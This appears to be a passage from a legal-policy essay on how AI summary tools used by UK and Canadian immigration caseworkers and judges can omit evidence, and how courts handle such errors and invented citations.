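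US courts treat competent translation as part of the constitutional right to due process, but applicants must also show prejudice, meaning that a better translation could have changed the outcome. In Perez-Lastor v. INS (2000), a federal appeals court heard the case of a Quiché-speaking Guatemalan whose answers at his hearing often didn't fit the questions. The court looked for words shown to be mistranslated, unresponsive answers and signs that he had trouble understanding, and it found prejudice. Applicants must normally raise translation problems with the Board of Immigration Appeals before going to court.

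The rule on objection should cause little difficulty for an applicant whose summary was faulty. A person who can't follow an interpreter usually notices during the interview and can object then. The shopkeeper wasn't present when ACS generated his summary, and nobody told him about it, so he can't object until he finds out. If a court counted his silence against him, the Home Office would benefit from not having told him.

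It is harder to decide whether applicants should have to show that a faulty summary caused them prejudice. Canadian courts can do without this requirement for interpretation errors because a Dari speaker and an English-speaking official can communicate only through the interpreter, so a claimant whose interpreter fails has not really had a hearing. A caseworker with a summary also has the transcript, and if she read it carefully, a faulty summary did the applicant no harm. If every faulty summary made a refusal unlawful, thousands of refusals could be overturned, including many by caseworkers who had noticed the error and disregarded the faulty text.

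The Canadian standard also asks too much of a summary, which has to leave most things out.

The American requirement of prejudice therefore fits summaries better, provided the burden of proof is split. The shopkeeper should have to show that the missing fact might have mattered to his claim. The Home Office should then have to show that the caseworker knew about it anyway, since only the Home Office has access to the log, the caseworker's notes and the caseworker. No court is known to have adopted this rule, but it would follow from the purpose of requiring prejudice, which is to separate harmless errors from harmful ones.

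The error itself should be easier to prove in cases about summaries than in cases about interpreters. An applicant who complains about an interpreter needs the audio and someone who knows both languages, and two translators may disagree. A lawyer can compare a summary with an English transcript in about an hour, if the Home Office has kept the summary.

### Canadian rulings on Chinook

Canadian judges have considered similar arguments about Chinook, an Excel-based program that displays information from visa files in columns. Applicants were challenging its use by 2022, when a court decided the study-permit case Ocran. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, discusses Ocran in its account of the litigation.

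Justice Grammond of the Federal Court quashed another refusal in which the officer had not dealt properly with the applicant's study plan. He did not know whether the software had caused this, but he wrote that if a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable. An asylum decision based on a summary that left out the police visits could be unreasonable for the same reason.

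The Federal Court examined the argument more thoroughly in *Mehrara v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). An Iranian woman with a degree in chemical engineering wanted to study management in Canada and bring her son. A visa officer refused her application, doubting that the course fitted her career or that she would go home afterwards. The officer's notes recorded the use of Chinook, which can also provide ready-made refusal reasons for officers to adapt to each case.

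The woman's lawyers argued that Chinook had restricted, or "fettered", the officer's freedom to decide. Courts presume that an official has considered all the evidence. The lawyers asked the judge to drop this presumption whenever an officer uses the tool, arguing that an officer is less likely to see everything when a program organises and summarises the application. They filed an expert affidavit of 1,105 pages, including exhibits.

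Justice Battista rejected both arguments. He called the claim about fettering "speculative", partly because the lawyers' estimate of how long the officer spent on the file depended on untested assumptions. He also kept the presumption, because without it officials would have to list and analyse every piece of evidence.

But the judge quashed the refusal. The woman had explained that her business stopped during the pandemic, that she wanted to start another, and what skills the course would give her. The officer wrote that it was unclear why a self-employed person would study. She won because the officer's reasons did not match her evidence, and she did not have to prove anything about the software.

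This approach works well for applicants who get reasons they can compare with their evidence, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a tool is faulty. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the judgment means that a judicial review like this one isn't the place to obtain more information about the software. If Chinook had hidden the same part of a thousand study plans, the court could have quashed all thousand refusals because their reasons were inadequate, without anyone learning that the software had caused the problem.

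### Who made the decision

An official who holds a legal power can't pass it to someone who has no authority to use it. In the UK, the law gives asylum decisions to the Home Secretary, and since Carltona (1943) the courts have accepted that civil servants can make such decisions in a minister's name. A caseworker may take advice but may not let the adviser make the decision, and nothing authorises a language model to decide an asylum claim.

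Using ACS or APS as the Home Office describes would not break the rule against delegation. The barristers who advised Open Rights Group think that, as they currently understand the tools, caseworkers are not delegating decisions, because they use the tools as an aid and still make up their own minds. They add that this could change if practice changes. A summary doesn't recommend an outcome, so even a caseworker who reads nothing else has to make a decision herself. A better ground for challenging that decision is that she failed to consider the evidence.

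The rule will matter more if software writes the reasons. In Pintarich (2018), an Australian tax officer entered details into a template system, which produced a letter that appeared to settle a man's tax debt for less than he owed. Most of the judges held that the letter didn't record a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. British courts don't have to follow that ruling, but it suggests that a refusal might not count as a decision if a caseworker pasted in the reasons without having reached those conclusions. The Home Office is planning a writing assistant, so such cases could arise.

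In the Moroccan woman's case, the Upper Tribunal judge could find that the cited CPIN didn't exist without establishing who or what had written the letter. A US judge had better evidence of how officials produced a text. In Chicago Headline Club v. Noem (2025), a case about force used by federal immigration agents, Judge Sara Ellis described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a brief description and some images. The finished report would not have revealed this. She thought the use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports were inaccurate.

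### Proving what the caseworker read

Courts have no record of how a caseworker read a summary, and in Mehrara the Canadian department had also not kept the information that Chinook showed the officer. The woman's lawyers didn't ask the court to order its release because there was nothing to release. Justice Battista replied that they should have asked anyway, and that a court could consider any missing relevant material when judging whether the decision was justified and transparent. In principle, a department can therefore lose a case because it kept no records. In this case, he thought the evidence and the reasons were sufficient.

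A judge can often infer from the reasons alone that an official overlooked something. Let $m$ be the probability that the caseworker missed a fact, and $s$ the probability that she would leave it out of the refusal letter even if she had considered it. If the letter doesn't mention it, the probability that she missed it is

$$\frac{m}{m + (1-m)\,s}.$$

In this example, $m$ is 10%. A caseworker who knew about a central fact would nearly always discuss it, so $s$ might be 5%. She would usually not mention a minor one, so $s$ might be 80%. If the applicant then obtains the summary and shows that it left the fact out, $m$ might rise to 40%.

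| Fact missing from the letter | Probability that she missed it, without the summary | With the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central | 69% | 93% |
| Apparently minor | 12% | 45% |

These numbers are invented, but they reflect a rule that Justice Battista repeated, that an applicant should have little trouble showing that an official overlooked evidence if the evidence was important. An applicant who relies on a central fact can win without the summary, so the summary matters most to one whose claim depends on a passing remark about a cousin's militia. That applicant has almost no case without the summary and, even with it, still needs further evidence, such as a log showing that the caseworker never opened that part of the transcript.

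Applicants in Britain have some ways to get this evidence. In judicial review, public authorities owe the court a duty of candour and must explain honestly how they reached the decision and disclose what is relevant. An applicant who asks whether ACS summarised his interview, and what the summary contained, should get an answer if it bears on his challenge.

In an appeal, the Home Office must send the tribunal the interview record and any unpublished document that it relies on. It would probably argue that it need not send the summary because it relies on the record instead. Appellants will seldom need to contest this, because the judge decides the facts afresh. The summary is therefore easiest to ignore in an appeal. It matters more in a judicial review, but it is hardest to obtain beforehand.

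### What tribunals demand of lawyers

Courts and tribunals question immigration lawyers who submit invented cases much more directly about software. In the Upper Tribunal's *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025), a barrister relied on a judgment called Y (China), which does not exist. The citation he gave belongs to YH (Iraq), the ruling on anxious scrutiny. When the judges asked him to show them the relevant passage, he couldn't. They gave him a recent High Court ruling on invented citations to read over lunch. During the break he asked ChatGPT about Y (China), then told the tribunal that the case was genuine and named three judges who had supposedly decided it.

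The tribunal referred the legal representative who cited the invented case to his regulator, but not to the police, because it accepted that he hadn't known ChatGPT could invent cases. The judges also found that the false citation might have persuaded a First-tier Tribunal judge to give permission to appeal. If so, that specialist judge missed an invented case that a quick search would have exposed.

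In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), decided in November 2025, a solicitor had filed grounds containing several false citations, which his brother, a junior caseworker, had drafted. The tribunal held that it didn't matter whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted the citations, because a qualified lawyer has to check them. A supervisor who fails to check is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work. The judges also asked Google's AI about another invented case, and it named a different panel of judges each time they reworded the question.

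The tribunal has also changed its claim form for judicial review, which now requires a lawyer to sign a statement that every cited authority exists, that the citation leads to it and that it supports the point. Invented citations still appear, and a count of suspected and confirmed cases across UK courts reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

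Judges also ask applicants' witnesses about AI. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes an appeal in which a judge noticed that a witness's letter ended with an offer to adapt it to a more formal format. When asked about this, the witness said he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and had his daughter compare the two versions. The Home Office's representative didn't argue that this made the letter less reliable, but the judge criticised the appellant's solicitors for not noticing the offer before they filed the letter.

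The Upper Tribunal has taken a similar approach to fraud. It warned that false documents made with AI could threaten the whole appeals system, but it also said that suspected use of AI is not in itself a sign of fraud (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*).

Caseworkers don't face equivalent demands. The new claim form doesn't apply to refusal letters, and caseworkers have no professional regulator like a barrister's. They don't normally give evidence either, so a judge can't ask one how she produced a paragraph. If a letter cites a document that doesn't exist, usually either the applicant wins or the Home Office has to decide again. The caseworker who wrote the letter may not hear about the error.

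There are reasons to treat lawyers' errors differently from errors in refusal letters. Lawyers owe personal duties to the tribunal, and judges depend on them to describe the law honestly. The Home Office's own lawyers owe the same duties when they cite cases. But a refusal letter is the decision under challenge, and the applicant can attack everything in it.

But none of this is a reason to exempt a caseworker from confirming that her sources exist. The tribunal's reasoning about the trainee and ChatGPT also applies to her, and the three parts of the lawyers' statement would suit a refusal letter. Checking that a CPIN exists takes a minute. Confirming that it supports the sentence citing it would require her to read the passage, which the Home Office says she must do anyway. The statement would not address omissions, because she cannot certify a source that the software never showed her.

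### When the judge uses a summary too

Immigration judges have also started to use similar tools. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, they have been trained on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot and officially approved to use it to prepare hearings and write decisions. The training materials encourage them to generate case outlines, indexes of the evidence, summaries with timelines, and lists of disputed issues that can go straight into a decision template. Judges must not use Copilot for analysis and remain responsible for their decisions. The courts service says the tool mainly transcribes decisions that judges dictate and does not help weigh evidence.

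The ban on analysis has the same problem as the Home Office's claim that ACS only prepares material. A list of disputed issues sets out for the judge what the case is about. If the model leaves out the shopkeeper's visits to the police, it may list the issue as whether the police in his country can protect people, when it should be whether they would protect him.

Judges also have better safeguards than caseworkers. They hear the applicant in person, and each side can correct a wrong impression. The risk is greatest when an appellant has no lawyer, or when the judge decides on the papers without a hearing.

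Two tools may also make the same mistake. If ACS and the judge's tool each leave out a particular kind of fact 3% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will omit it in 0.09% of cases. If the judge's tool omits half of the facts that ACS omits, the figure is

$$0.03 \times 0.5 = 1.5\%,$$

which is almost 17 times as high. Some overlap is likely, since both tools appear to use models from OpenAI and both may treat a passing remark as unimportant. The judge would then confirm the caseworker's view of the case partly because both had read similar summaries.

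Judges can also ask the tool whether a draft decision deals fully with the evidence and submissions. This could be its most valuable use, because people are bad at noticing omissions. But the check works only if the tool compares the draft with the original evidence. If it uses a summary that omits the police visits, it won't detect that the draft omits them too.

Judges don't generally have to reveal how they prepared, but Judge McNall, who sits in the tax tribunal, did so voluntarily. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes him saying he was using AI in a decision for the first time. He summarised the documents with Copilot Chat, which the Law Gazette reports is available on all judges' devices. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that he checked the summaries for accuracy, did no legal research with AI and made the judgment entirely himself.

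His statement is a good model for immigration judges. Without a similar statement, a losing appellant who suspects that a summary misled the judge has the same difficulty proving it as before, and fewer grounds for appeal. Appeals from the First-tier Tribunal are limited to errors of law, so the appellant would have to show from the written decision that the judge had ignored material evidence.

### A new appeals body

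The UK government plans to replace the First-tier Tribunal with an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, which would decide asylum appeals under the UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*. The Bill reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). The UK government's impact assessment, *Immigration and Asylum Bill IA*, argues that trained, independent adjudicators would make appeals fairer and faster and help the system cope with pressure.

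Applicants would still have a merits appeal, but most adjudicators would need no legal qualification. Senior adjudicators would need two years in legal practice or comparable experience. Tribunal judges normally need five years, according to the barrister Adrian Berry's critique, *The proposed ‘Independent Immigration Appeals Authority’* (Cosmopolis, 2026). Bell doubts that the government can recruit and train enough good adjudicators by its target of late 2027. She also objects that the Home Secretary, whose department is a party to the appeals, would appoint the authority's first leaders and could attach conditions to its funding.

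Noticing that a summary has left out two visits to the police takes time, curiosity and a willingness to read the record, and some people without legal qualifications will do this better than some judges. But new adjudicators under pressure to clear a backlog would have much the same reasons as new caseworkers to rely on a summary.

Adjudicators' mistakes would also be harder to correct than a caseworker's. The Bill would allow challenges to most of their decisions only through the authority's own review or an appeal to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. An adjudicator would therefore often be the last person able to decide the facts afresh. If that adjudicator relied on a summary with the same gap as the caseworker's, the shopkeeper would again have to prove that someone had overlooked his evidence.
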